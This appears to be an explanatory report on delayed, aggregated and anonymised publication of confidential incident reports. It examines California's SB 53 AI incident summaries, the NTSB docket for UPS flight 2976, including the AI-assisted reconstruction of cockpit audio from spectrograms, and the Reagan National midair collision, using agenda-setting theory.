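# Delayed and Summary Publication of Confidential Incident Reports

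## Confidential incident reports and how problems reach the political agenda

An incident report is an account of an accident, failure or near miss that a firm, professional or member of the public files with an authority. Airlines and drug makers have filed them for decades, and California has required the developers of the largest AI models to do so since January 2026. Authorities collect these reports because a single firm or doctor rarely sees enough cases to recognise a pattern. If thirty hospitals each see one case of liver failure in a patient on the same new drug, each hospital has little reason to suspect the drug, but a regulator that receives all thirty reports has grounds to investigate. Reports of near misses also help authorities find patterns, and near misses are much more common than disasters.

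After the authority receives the reports, it has to decide who else may read them. It can publish them as they arrive, keep them secret, or choose an option in between. Under delayed publication, it releases a record after a fixed time or once an investigation has reached a certain stage. Under aggregated publication, it releases counts, categories or trends instead of the individual reports. It can also anonymise a release by removing details that identify a person or a company.

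Three American arrangements differ in what they make public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opens a public docket of factual evidence for an investigation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database of adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a medical product, whether or not the product caused them. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report serious events, called "critical safety incidents", to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must summarise them in an anonymised annual report.

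The usual argument for confidentiality starts with candour, since a pilot or engineer who expects a report to appear in a newspaper or courtroom has a reason to write less, or to file nothing where filing is voluntary. Reports can also contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that an attacker could use before anyone repairs it, and early accounts are often wrong, so a firm may be blamed for something it did not do. California's SB 53 reflects some of these concerns. According to the text at Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, the Attorney General and Cal OES must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security when they pass reports on. But people exposed to a hazard have a fair claim to know about it, and a firm that expects publicity has one more reason to fix the fault. Outsiders may also catch problems that the regulator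 missed or preferred not to pursue, but if only the regulator has the reports, it decides, in effect, which problems others can raise.

### Four choices in any release

An authority can be generous on one aspect of a release and strict on another. One aspect is timing, where a delay may come from a rule or from the publication schedule. If an authority reports once a year, an incident that it finishes reviewing just after one report comes out waits about twelve months for the next. The average wait is six months if reviews finish at an even rate through the year.

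The authority also has to choose between publishing single cases and totals. A reader given a total of fourteen incidents cannot tell whether all were small faults or one nearly killed people. Whether to name the company is a separate decision from whether to name the people involved, since a release can fully protect a patient's identity and still identify the drug's maker. Outsiders can sometimes work out whom an anonymised release describes by matching it with other information, which is called re-identification. Releases also differ in whether anyone has checked the facts. Checking takes time, so an authority that publishes only verified information will usually publish late.

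| Release | How late | Cases or totals | Company named? | Facts checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB docket | Usually months after the accident | Single case | Yes | Yes, by investigators; the finding on cause comes later |
| FDA adverse-event database | Little delay, with regular updates | Single cases, which users can also count | Yes, through the product | No; a report does not prove that the product did the harm |
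| SB 53 annual report | Up to about a year after Cal OES reviews an incident | Totals | No | Cal OES reviews incidents first |

The bottom row is based on the statute and an official timetable. SB 53 exempts the underlying incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. It calls instead for "anonymized and aggregated information." The first edition is due on 1 January 2027 and covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the preceding report, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. "Reviewed" could mean a full investigation or one careful reading. As CalMatters (2025) pointed out, the reports may clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but readers will not learn which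 models were involved.

The three designs differ in several ways at once, so they are hard to compare directly. The docket is probably the best place to look for the effect of delay, because it is late but otherwise open. The SB 53 report will be late, aggregated and anonymous, so if it draws no attention, nobody will be able to tell from it alone which of those features was responsible.

### Indicators, focusing events and the attention cycle

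Political scientists use "agenda-setting" to mean the process by which a few problems, out of many, get the attention of people in government. The agenda-setting force of a release is its ability to get the press, legislators or regulators to take up a problem they were not already dealing with.

Much of the modern work on how problems reach the political agenda starts from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which is based on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. In Kingdon's model, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions run in three largely separate streams, and new policy becomes possible in the short periods when someone joins them. Problems come to notice mainly through changes in indicators and through focusing events. An indicator is a regularly published figure, such as the unemployment rate, that policymakers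 use to judge how large a problem is. A focusing event is something sudden and harmful that draws attention to a problem.

Kingdon thought that figures alone were often too weak to put a problem on the political agenda. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) quotes him as writing that problems "need a little push", which may come from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Air travel is the standard example. Flying is safer than driving, but plane crashes draw more attention because the deaths happen in one place at one moment, while road deaths are scattered over thousands of places and days. Even one crash may not be enough. The transport specialists Kingdon interviewed brought up aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and the loss of a DC-10 in Chicago within a year of each other.

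Kingdon defined focusing events loosely, and Birkland tightened the definition in *After Disaster* (1997) so that researchers could use it for measurement. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm is or could be concentrated on a definable area or community of interest. The last condition, which bears most directly on confidential reports, is that the event is "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously" (1997 wording, as reproduced in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). This condition is included because officials who learn of a failure well before everyone else can settle on a description of it, or quietly repair it, before anyone asks. The event is called "potential" because, in Birkland's view, nobody can know in advance how much attention it will draw.

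It is less clear how much simultaneity matters. DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with the definition and found that it failed most of the conditions. It was global, it was not sudden as an earthquake is, and American health agencies were already responding in the first week of January 2020, while widespread news coverage began only in February and March. It still overwhelmed the agenda. The team counted entries in the *Congressional Record* and stories in the *New York Times* over 103 quarters, and they report almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* for each rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, or about 1.7 million people. (They took the percentage directly from the model's coefficient. The usual conversion for this kind of model gives roughly a doubling.) So a large enough harm can reach the agenda without being discovered simultaneously. A summary of a year's confidential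 incidents is unlikely to describe anything on that scale, and if it did, the public would already know.

Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the pre-problem stage, conditions may be at their worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public, who are also optimistic that society can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, people gradually realise what a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things alone. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged and others get bored, and usually a newer issue begins to replace it. In the post-problem stage, attention returns only in brief bursts.

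If the idea of an issue-attention cycle is roughly right, evidence published late is at a disadvantage. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the organisational history of American government and found that organisational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. A record published eighteen months after an accident may well appear when the public has lost interest and the agency has finished reorganising. Birkland adds that people who oppose a change gain by slowing the process until alarm fades and attention turns to costs. A long period of confidentiality causes the same delay, whether or not anybody intended it.

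Downs observed that even in the post-problem stage, the institutions and programmes created at the height of interest usually survive, and that problems which have been through the cycle get more attention on average than undiscovered ones. Committee staff and a few safety groups may therefore be ready to use a late release about a known hazard. Birkland is more optimistic than Downs about lasting change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for instance, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

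### What delay, totals and anonymity take away

These accounts imply that delayed publication stops the public from learning of an incident at the same time as the regulator and the firm. By the time the public reads the record, they have known its contents for months, and the firm can often say it has since fixed the fault. Legislators and the public may still learn the details together on the day of release, so it can still cause some surprise, but the harm is no longer recent.

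An event in Birkland's sense happens at a particular time and place, but a total such as "fourteen incidents last year" gives neither. Downs thought that a problem needs some intrinsically exciting quality to hold the public's interest. He gave the urban riots of the 1960s as an example, since concern about their causes fell sharply once television stopped showing the riots every night. A row in an annual table lacks that exciting quality from the start.

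Anonymising incident reports removes the party to blame. Birkland allows that the "place" of an event can be an organisation, so a release that hides the company also hides the place. The hearings after the *Exxon Valdez* spill suggest that naming matters. Birkland found that environmental groups testified more often than before and were more likely to mention specific spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they described oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the *Exxon Valdez*. An anonymised total also presents incidents as a general problem, because it doesn't identify any of them.

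With all three gone, a summary can work only as an indicator, which is a weaker role, though there is decent evidence that indicators have some effect. In *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators*, Kristensen, Mortensen and colleagues (2022) matched more than 220,000 parliamentary questions from seven countries with figures on 17 problems, including unemployment, crime and water pollution, some going back as far as 1960. Politicians asked more about a problem when it was bad, when it was getting worse and when their country compared poorly with others. They reacted much more to bad news than to good. These findings are in slight tension with Kingdon's view that figures need a push to get attention, but the study deliberately left out journalists and interest groups, who may have provided that push.

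The same findings suggest that a new indicator will start out weak. The first SB 53 report will have no earlier edition to compare with, and no outside benchmark unless another authority publishes figures using the same definitions. Without a benchmark, a reader who learns that California received reports of a dozen critical safety incidents in 2026 cannot judge whether that is many. The reports cannot show a trend until 2028 at the earliest. Verification has little bearing on whether something is a focusing event, but it matters a good deal for an indicator. Kristensen and colleagues chose figures from bodies such as the OECD, which politicians rarely dispute, and politicians do not defer in the same way to a count of unverified reports.

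Speed also matters, and slow releases have a partial advantage. Rob DeLeo's *Information Matters…Sometimes* (2017) compared American responses to influenza and Ebola. When cases accumulated within weeks or months, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, attention was almost certain, but few new national laws followed because nobody had time to prepare solutions and build coalitions. When cases accumulated slowly, Congress often ignored them, as it did the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s, but substantive change was more likely if they did gain attention. Avian influenza infected small numbers of people in Southeast Asia between 2004 and 2007, and Congress passed two preparedness laws in those years. In the later study of the *Congressional Record*, a rise of about eight avian influenza cases in a quarter was associated with roughly a third more entries. So few cases presumably drew this much attention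 because they pointed to a possible catastrophe, and a short list of AI incidents might conceivably be read in the same way.

DeLeo adds, however, that numbers change policy only if organised interests are ready to fight over them. For published incident data, this means a journalist, safety group, lawyer or researcher has to turn the raw record into a story or a demand. Indicators are also more readily accepted in public health, where hardly anyone disputes a count of cases, than they would be in AI, where it is much easier to argue about what counts as a critical safety incident.

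The prediction has two weaknesses. First, DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between indicators and focusing events, because figures that rise fast enough can reach the agenda much as a disaster does. An annual report makes this less likely, since a burst of incidents in March and a steady trickle all year produce the same total. Second, a late release might contain what Kingdon calls a "powerful symbol", such as a single photograph or transcript, that draws attention even though the accident itself is no longer news. Birkland proposes to drop symbols from the definition of a focusing event because they have no definite time and place, but they could still have this effect. A docket could produce it because it contains that sort of material, but a table of totals hardly could.

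### How to tell whether a release had any force

When a release affects the political agenda, news stories, hearings, bills, and agency orders or new rules soon follow. Researchers have mostly counted these. Parliamentary questions are a good early sign because they are quick to ask, but for the same reason they are evidence of interest and not of much commitment. Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, but acknowledged that some fade much sooner and others take far longer. News coverage should change within days or weeks of a release. A statute may take most of the two years, and a longer wait gives other causes more time to intervene.

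The main confound is that the event may already have been famous. If newspapers write about a plane crash on the day its docket opens, they may be responding to the new evidence or just using the occasion to write about the crash again. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 is an extreme case. It reported in 2004, well after Congress had passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security, so its findings influenced neither. Congress did reorganise the intelligence agencies that December, largely on the commission's advice, but because the attacks were so famous, this law is weak evidence for the effect of delayed publication in general.

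Researchers can partly separate the effect of a release from the attention an incident was already getting. Coverage in the weeks before the release gives a baseline for the weeks after it. Researchers can also check whether later stories and bills depend on facts that nobody outside the investigation had before. A bill drafted before the release owes little to it, even if the sponsor cites the document at a hearing. The best evidence would come from incidents that hardly anyone had heard of until the authority published. Those are hard to study because a release that nobody noticed leaves few records, and a search that starts with well-known cases will find mostly releases that drew attention.

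## How the NTSB holds back and then releases its evidence

The NTSB releases what it learns about a major crash in stages, usually over one to two years. It opens the public docket partway through and gives its judgement on the cause last. The investigation of UPS flight 2976 has gone through most of these stages since November 2025. Outsiders used the docket from that investigation to recreate sound that the agency is not allowed to release, which exposed a weakness in the system.

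The aircraft, an MD-11 freighter, took off from Louisville, Kentucky, on the afternoon of 4 November 2025. As the nose lifted, the left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing broke away, and the plane crashed into buildings just beyond the airport. The crash killed the three crew members and eleven people on the ground. A twelfth person on the ground died of injuries 51 days later.

### Launch, parties and the first month

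After a major accident the NTSB sends a "go-team" of specialists in fields such as aircraft structures, engines and human performance. The team for flight 2976 travelled to Louisville the next day. The NTSB has about 400 employees, and its web pages give different figures for its yearly caseload of aviation accidents and incidents, about 2,000 in *The Party System* and about 1,200 in *The Investigative Process*. It can't supply all the expertise itself, so it borrows experts by making the organisations involved "parties" to the investigation. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* lists the parties for flight 2976 as UPS, Boeing, the engine maker GE Aerospace, the pilots' union, the Teamsters and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. Their staff joined ten working groups, each with an NTSB chairman.

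Boeing's engineers can read the design records of an MD-11 better than almost anyone, but Boeing also has a lot to lose from what an accident investigation finds. Part 831 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets conditions to address this conflict of interest. Only the FAA has a right to take part; every other party serves at the NTSB's discretion, and the agency can remove one that withholds information or ignores instructions. A party's representative may not be a lawyer or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB the findings.

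The parties also may not release anything they learn from the investigation until the NTSB has published it, unless the investigator in charge approves. The main exception is that a party may pass information to its own people who need it to fix a safety problem, so the rule restricts disclosure much more than it restricts safety action. UPS grounded its MD-11s on 7 November, on Boeing's recommendation, and a day later the FAA barred all MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them.

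During the first days, the public hears only from the NTSB. The NTSB's *Media Resources* describes a daily briefing at the scene, where possible, and a press team that usually stays two to five days. The briefers give facts but don't interpret them. They may describe what investigators first heard on the cockpit voice recorder, in short, carefully checked points. At the last briefing in Louisville, on 7 November, the NTSB disclosed that the recorder had picked up a repeating bell that rang until the recording ended, as AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash* reported. The working groups meet every evening, but NTSB (2024) guidance for parties excludes the media and attorneys from those meetings.

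A preliminary report follows after roughly a month, with the facts gathered so far but no finding on cause. The one for flight 2976 came out on 20 November, sixteen days after the crash, judging by the date on a still in *UPS Plane Crash*, from the Louisville television station WDRB. Investigators had already found fatigue cracks, which grow slowly under repeated load, in the metal lugs that attached the pylon to the wing. They also described a similar accident, the loss of a DC-10 in Chicago in 1979, which was one of the two crashes that had led Kingdon's interviewees to think about air safety.

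The NTSB can publish updates whenever it sees reason to. In January 2026 it released an *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, which traced a second set of fatigue cracks to a bearing inside the mount and disclosed that Boeing had written to airlines in 2011 about failures of such bearings.

### The hearing, the docket and the final report

The NTSB holds a public hearing in some investigations, when it decides that one is in the public interest. Witnesses testify under oath, and the agency can compel them to appear. Only board members, investigators and parties may ask questions, and they may not ask about fault or legal liability. The board does no analysis at a hearing, so a two-day session can produce a great deal of evidence without reaching a conclusion.

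On 16 April 2026, the NTSB announced the hearing on flight 2976, which it held on 19 and 20 May. The NTSB (2026) had promised to open the docket at the start of the hearing, 196 days after the crash.

No rule fixes how many days pass before the NTSB releases its evidence, and the regulations are not entirely consistent about the stage of the investigation at which it does so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records from accident investigations*, the NTSB compiles a docket "upon completion" of an investigation, while under the same code's *Public docket* it sets one up after the accident and adds material as it becomes available. In practice, the agency opens the docket after it has finished gathering facts but before it has analysed them. A hearing can bring the date forward, because the exhibits have to be online by the day it begins. The transcript of the testimony follows in about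 four weeks.

When another country leads the investigation of an air accident, the NTSB must withhold its records until that country issues its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. The other country can agree to an earlier release. For domestic accidents, the NTSB largely sets its own timetable.

After the facts are gathered, the parties lose access to the NTSB's work and take no part in the analysis or in writing the report. Each may still submit its own view of the cause and its own proposed recommendations, which go into the docket. The NTSB posted the submissions on flight 2976 on 1 July 2026. *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (Betz, 2026) reported that UPS and Boeing disagreed in their submissions about maintenance guidance and inspections.

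The five-member board then adopts a final report, sometimes at a public meeting, where parties and families may not address the members. In smaller cases an office director can approve the report instead. The report gives the probable cause and usually most of the safety recommendations, although the NTSB can issue urgent ones at any time. The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations, so its staff follow up with the regulators and companies involved and press them to act. A party that disagrees with the findings can petition the board to reconsider, and the petition goes into the docket too.

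| Stage | Usual timing | UPS flight 2976 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | At once or nearly so | 5 November 2025 |
| On-scene briefings | Daily where possible, for two to five days | Last one on 7 November 2025 |
| Preliminary report | About a month after the accident | 20 November 2025 |
| Investigative update | When the NTSB sees a need | January 2026 |
| Hearing, if any | During fact-gathering | 19–20 May 2026 |
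| Docket opens | After fact-gathering, or by the day of the hearing | 19 May 2026 |
| Parties' submissions | By a date that the investigator in charge sets | Posted 1 July 2026 |
| Final report | 12 to 24 months after the accident | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |

### What enters the docket and what stays out

A docket holds the working groups' factual reports, along with interview transcripts, laboratory results, photographs and other documents that the NTSB considers relevant. Anyone can read it on the agency's website without filing a records request. If a crash leaves a usable cockpit voice recorder, the docket normally includes a transcript of what the crew said.

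Under section 1114 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the NTSB may not disclose any part of a cockpit voice or video recording. It must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at the hearing or, if there is no hearing, when most of the other factual reports enter the docket. Train crews and other surface transport workers have similar protection.

Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, an NPR report from May 2026, links the ban on releasing cockpit audio to the crash of Delta flight 1141 in 1988. The crew had joked about the flight attendants' dating habits shortly before takeoff, and the pilots and the airline were embarrassed when the audio was released. But the historical notes in the U.S. Code date the ban to 1982, with a restatement in November 1990, so the Delta crash can explain only the later version.

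Section 1154 of the U.S. Code also protects the audio in lawsuits. People suing over a crash generally cannot obtain the recording through discovery, the pre-trial stage when each side demands evidence from the other. A judge can make an exception after reviewing the recording in private, if the transcript alone would not allow a fair trial. The judge must then restrict the recording's use to that case, and it can go into evidence only under seal.

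Trade secrets have weaker protection than cockpit audio. The NTSB can share them with other agencies, congressional committees and courts under safeguards, and it can publish them to protect health and safety. The regulations allow disclosure where it is necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or the statement of probable cause. The company gets a chance to comment and at least ten days' notice. Safety data that a company volunteers outside an accident investigation is better protected, because the NTSB must keep it confidential if it finds that disclosure would discourage others from volunteering the same kind of data.

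The agency also leaves out the names of the people in an accident. The preliminary report on flight 2976 describes the captain by flying hours and licence, but it names the airline and the makers of the aircraft and engine, and lists each party's representative.

The docket also leaves out the investigators' own opinions. Facts are kept separate from analysis for a few reasons, not all of them related to accuracy. The board relies heavily on its staff's opinions when it deliberates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), and its employees may testify in lawsuits only about facts. If they could testify as experts, litigants on both sides would want them, and the agency would lose much of their time. The separation also lets companies help establish the facts without helping to reach the conclusions.

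Separating the facts from the board's conclusions also has a legal use. Nobody may use any part of the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. The underlying facts are not protected in this way, and the statement that party representatives sign acknowledges that factual information from the investigation may be used in litigation. A candid answer to an investigator could therefore hurt an airline in court, but the airline does not have to fear a jury reading the board's finding on cause. Lawyers and journalists get evidence from the docket without a conclusion, and have to work out for themselves what it means.

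### What the delay buys

The most obvious benefit of holding back the evidence is accuracy. Each group chairman writes a factual report and asks the parties in the group to verify it before publication. When an airline and a manufacturer check the same report, each has a reason to catch errors that favour the other.

But early facts can mislead even when they are correct. In November 2025 the NTSB disclosed that the plane had completed 21,043 flight cycles (roughly, takeoffs and landings), and that two special inspections of the engine mount were not due until 28,000 and 29,200. A reader could fairly have concluded that the maintenance was in order and nobody had missed anything. The January update made Boeing look worse, because it showed that Boeing had written to airlines in 2011 about four bearing failures on three aircraft and told them that such a failure would not endanger a flight.

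By July, attention had moved back to UPS. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reported for the Associated Press that the airline had never required the enhanced bearing inspections that Boeing recommended. UPS blamed Boeing's mistaken assurance. Boeing and FAA officials had already acknowledged at the May hearing that they misunderstood the risk. Former investigator Jeff Guzzetti told Funk that UPS, Boeing, the FAA and a maintenance contractor all had some part in what happened. Anyone who had settled on a culprit in November or January would probably have had to change their mind, which is a decent argument for holding back at least the interpretation.

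Delay also helps with cooperation, though the evidence for this is less clear. Companies provide documents and engineers partly because they get to see the evidence, and partly because they know that rivals and opposing lawyers will not read it soon afterwards in the press. Companies do not always cooperate fully. In the investigation of TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded in 1996, Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies on whether vapour in the centre fuel tank could ignite. It later emerged that the company had held back a study of military 747s that dealt with this question. The Rand Corporation, which reviewed the NTSB's methods afterwards, still considered the party system essential because the firms involved had knowledge that the agency could not easily get elsewhere.

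Waiting also lets the NTSB publish one file containing the laboratory work, the maintenance history, the interviews and the companies' competing explanations, with the companies named throughout. A regulator that publishes reports as they arrive gives readers fragments, and they may never learn which ones belong together.

The drawback is that insiders learn most of this first. UPS, Boeing and the FAA had access to evidence for months while the public had a short report and a few updates, and because the parties stayed silent, there was only one official account. By Birkland's test of simultaneous discovery, this head start should weaken the docket. But 196 days overstates the gap, because the fatigue cracks became public in sixteen days and the 2011 letter in about ten weeks. The hearing and docket added testimony, documents and detail, so a docket is a less clean test of delay than its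 opening date suggests.

### The cockpit audio and the closure of the dockets

Investigators listening to the cockpit recording from flight 2976 noticed a high-pitched ringing, which nobody could explain, that began just after the nose lifted. To study it, they made spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a recording over time, and the NTSB published these in the docket. The docket also had a transcript of the crew's conversation, as the law requires.

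Scott Manley, an engineer who makes videos about aviation and space, saw the images and suggested on social media that the NTSB had accidentally released the audio, which some of Manley's followers took as a challenge. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and had no background in audio, told NPR that turning the pictures back into sound took about ten minutes with AI tools. McElhone did not post the result, but others posted theirs. According to Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots*, the reconstructions covered roughly the last 30 seconds of the flight.

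On Thursday 21 May, the day after the hearing ended, the NTSB took its entire docket system offline, removing thousands of investigations from public view because of a few pictures in one of them. In a notice titled *Docket Status*, it blamed advances in "image recognition and computational methods". NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called posts that used the audio "disgusting" and urged social media platforms to remove them. Appealing to the platforms may have been the best option available, since section 1114 restricts what the board may disclose and does not mention private people who make their own approximations of audio.

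The system partly reopened within days. Particle News' *NTSB restores public docket as it reviews AI recreated cockpit audio* reported that 42 dockets were still closed, including the one for UPS flight 2976. By 30 May, Michigan Public was reporting that the flight 2976 docket was open again and 41 others were under review. The two figures are consistent if the flight 2976 docket was the only one that reopened in between. It is not clear how many of the 41 have since reopened.

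That week KION, a California television station, quoted an NTSB spokesperson as saying that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture." This may well have been true inside the agency, but it isn't quite true in general. McElhone pointed out that the AI used existing tools and that somebody could have written the code by hand, only much more slowly. With AI, a curious amateur could finish in minutes a job that had needed a specialist with time to spare, and with enough amateurs looking at a famous crash, somebody was nearly certain to try.

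A redaction that is safe when an agency makes it can fail later, even if the file never changes. The NTSB had sorted its material by format. It could not release audio, had to release transcripts, and treated an image of a sound like any other image. Once outsiders could convert images back into audio, every old file of the same type was exposed at once, so the agency had to review its archive and not just one docket. The NTSB had the recording for six months before it published the images, and a longer delay would not have helped unless someone had thought to ask whether the images could be turned back into sound. An agency also can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Names can leak in a similar way when an authority anonymises reports from a small group of firms.

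The NTSB could easily over-correct. It published the spectrograms to show how it had tried to identify a sound, and at the end of May it still had not identified it. Outside engineers might have helped. A coarser image or a written description would probably have carried less risk, but each such cut makes the docket a bit less useful to the people who read it most closely. Manley, who is also a pilot, agreed that the agency should not have published the images, but thought the crew sounded calmer and more professional in the reconstructed audio than they had seemed in the transcript.

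The episode does not seem to have made the NTSB more secretive early in an investigation. After an Amazon cargo plane overran a runway in Miami in September 2026, killing five people, the agency again planned to describe the cockpit recording within days, according to ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026). A federal report released less than a month after the accident showed that a controller had failed to tell the pilots about possible strong tailwinds, according to Associated Press' *Federal report says pilots weren't warned about wind* (2026).

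## What late release of crash evidence has done to attention and law

The collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport in January 2025 is a good recent test of whether late evidence changes policy, because the NTSB released its evidence in several steps and the dates of the official responses are easy to establish. After an earlier crash, the 2008 rail collision at Chatsworth, California, Congress passed a law before the NTSB had held a hearing. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB took almost twenty months to release the docket, which contained a lot of new information. All three crashes were widely known from the first day, so they can't show whether a late release would draw attention to an accident that nobody had heard of.

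### The close calls near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying down the Potomac River hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest plane crash on US soil since 2001, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash* (Funk, 2026). The FAA immediately but temporarily restricted helicopter flights around the airport.

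The NTSB published its preliminary report forty-one days later, on 11 March. The same day, NTSB (2025) urged the FAA to permanently ban helicopters from that stretch of the river when planes were using certain runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass about 75 feet below a landing plane. According to Defense News (2025), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that commercial planes and helicopters near the airport had come close to each other 15,214 times from October 2021 through December 2024.

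News outlets quickly reported the number. FlightGlobal included it alongside Homendy's criticism that the FAA had failed for years to recognise the risk. Newsday quoted Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, who called the FAA's inaction a "shocking dereliction of duty". Senator Maria Cantwell told The Public's Radio that the data raised serious questions about how the route, Route 4, had been allowed to continue. Three days after the disclosure, the FAA removed that section of the route from its helicopter charts.

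The release had less force than its timing suggests. The press reported the new fact and the regulator acted within the week, but the FAA had already closed the airspace temporarily, so the disclosure could at most help make the closure permanent. The total may not even have been what mattered, because the recommendation rested mainly on the 75 feet. Investigators worked out that figure from the FAA's own charts and aerial measurements, and somebody could have done so years earlier.

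The total also depends on the definition of an encounter, which here meant that two aircraft were less than one nautical mile (1.85 km) apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), confirms the total, which was 1.6 percent of 944,179 flights in and out. The radar data did not show whether the pilots had each other in sight, and keeping apart visually was routine and permitted there. Only 85 of the encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, so a stricter definition would have produced a much less striking headline. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, Price (2026) said that the first estimates of close encounters had conflicted with later ones and that aviation had no standard definition of the term.

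### Who could have seen the pattern earlier

The FAA held most of the data before the crash, but in several systems with different readers.

| Source | Who could read it | What it held about the airport |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's voluntary reporting database | Anyone | 33 close calls between planes and helicopters, 1988–2024 |
| FAA near-collision database | Anyone, until 2021 | 30 near-collisions of all kinds, 1987–2021 |
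| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | Airlines and a confidential data-sharing programme | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020–October 2024 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA and the same programme | 90 close calls with helicopters, March 2013–March 2024 |
| Radar-based records of close encounters | Mainly FAA and the same programme | 15,214 encounters, October 2021–December 2024 |

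Anyone who searched the public databases would have found about one report a year from each. In one, from April 2024, an airline pilot described flying about 300 feet above a helicopter with no warning from the controllers, and suggested better separation between landing planes and helicopters flying along the river. The report, with names removed, was in a public database for months before the collision but had no visible effect on the route.

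The confidential programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, was supposed to find such patterns. By 2024 it had more than 250 member organisations, including 45 airlines. The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, strips identities from their data and gives members summaries and dashboards. It had noticed some risk near two bridges a little farther from the airport. But the airline that operated the jet, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all told investigators that the safety data they reviewed had not shown a raised risk of collision there. The NTSB found that nobody routinely added up the radar-based encounters, so there was effectively no total until investigators asked for one.

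An annual summary could have made Reagan National look safer than it was. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens, and the FAA can count how often it does so. Near Reagan National the rate was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which put the airport 114th out of 257. But the designers had switched off these commands below 900 feet during descent to spare pilots false alarms. The helicopters on Route 4 crossed the runway approach well below that height, so the count missed conflicts between them and landing airliners. Even an accurate ranking of airports by this measure, published in 2024, would have given readers no reason to pick out Reagan National.

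The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define a close encounter and list all such encounters, with their locations, in a public database. This is one of the 50 recommendations on the NTSB's investigation page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. Locations would help a good deal, because a map can show a cluster beside one runway even when the airport's overall rate looks ordinary.

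### From the hearing to a bill

The NTSB held its hearing from 30 July to 1 August 2025, and the supporting evidence was online by the first day, about six months after the crash. Some of the testimony was new. An Army official said the Pentagon had declined to fund a programme to monitor how crews flew their helicopters. A safety manager said the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. A senior FAA official said the agency now supported a wider requirement for ADS-B In, a cockpit system that shows pilots the aircraft around them. It works with ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's own position and was already compulsory in busy airspace, with exceptions for the military. In November 2024 the FAA had told the NTSB that it would not pursue further requirements for the technology.

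That change of position is probably the hearing's clearest result, although the FAA could have changed its mind at any time after the crash. On 29 July, the day before the first witness testified, Senator Ted Cruz had already introduced the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In and limit the military's exceptions. The Senate passed it that December, before the NTSB had adopted its final report. Judged by when the bill was drafted, neither the hearing nor the final report put the subject on the Senate's agenda.

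The final report came out on 27 January 2026, two days short of a year after the collision. In it, the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, for not reviewing its routes and data regularly, and for not acting on earlier recommendations. Four weeks later the House voted 264 to 133 for the Senate's bill, just short of the two-thirds it needed under the fast-track procedure. The House then passed a weaker bill of its own. Funk reported that from the spring onwards negotiators worked on a compromise to address the NTSB's 50 recommendations. So the report did influence the law's contents, because victims' families and reporters could check each draft against its recommendations.

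The late release of crash evidence did not make Congress hurry. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, described a standoff that had lasted for months by late July. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps identified in the report six months earlier.

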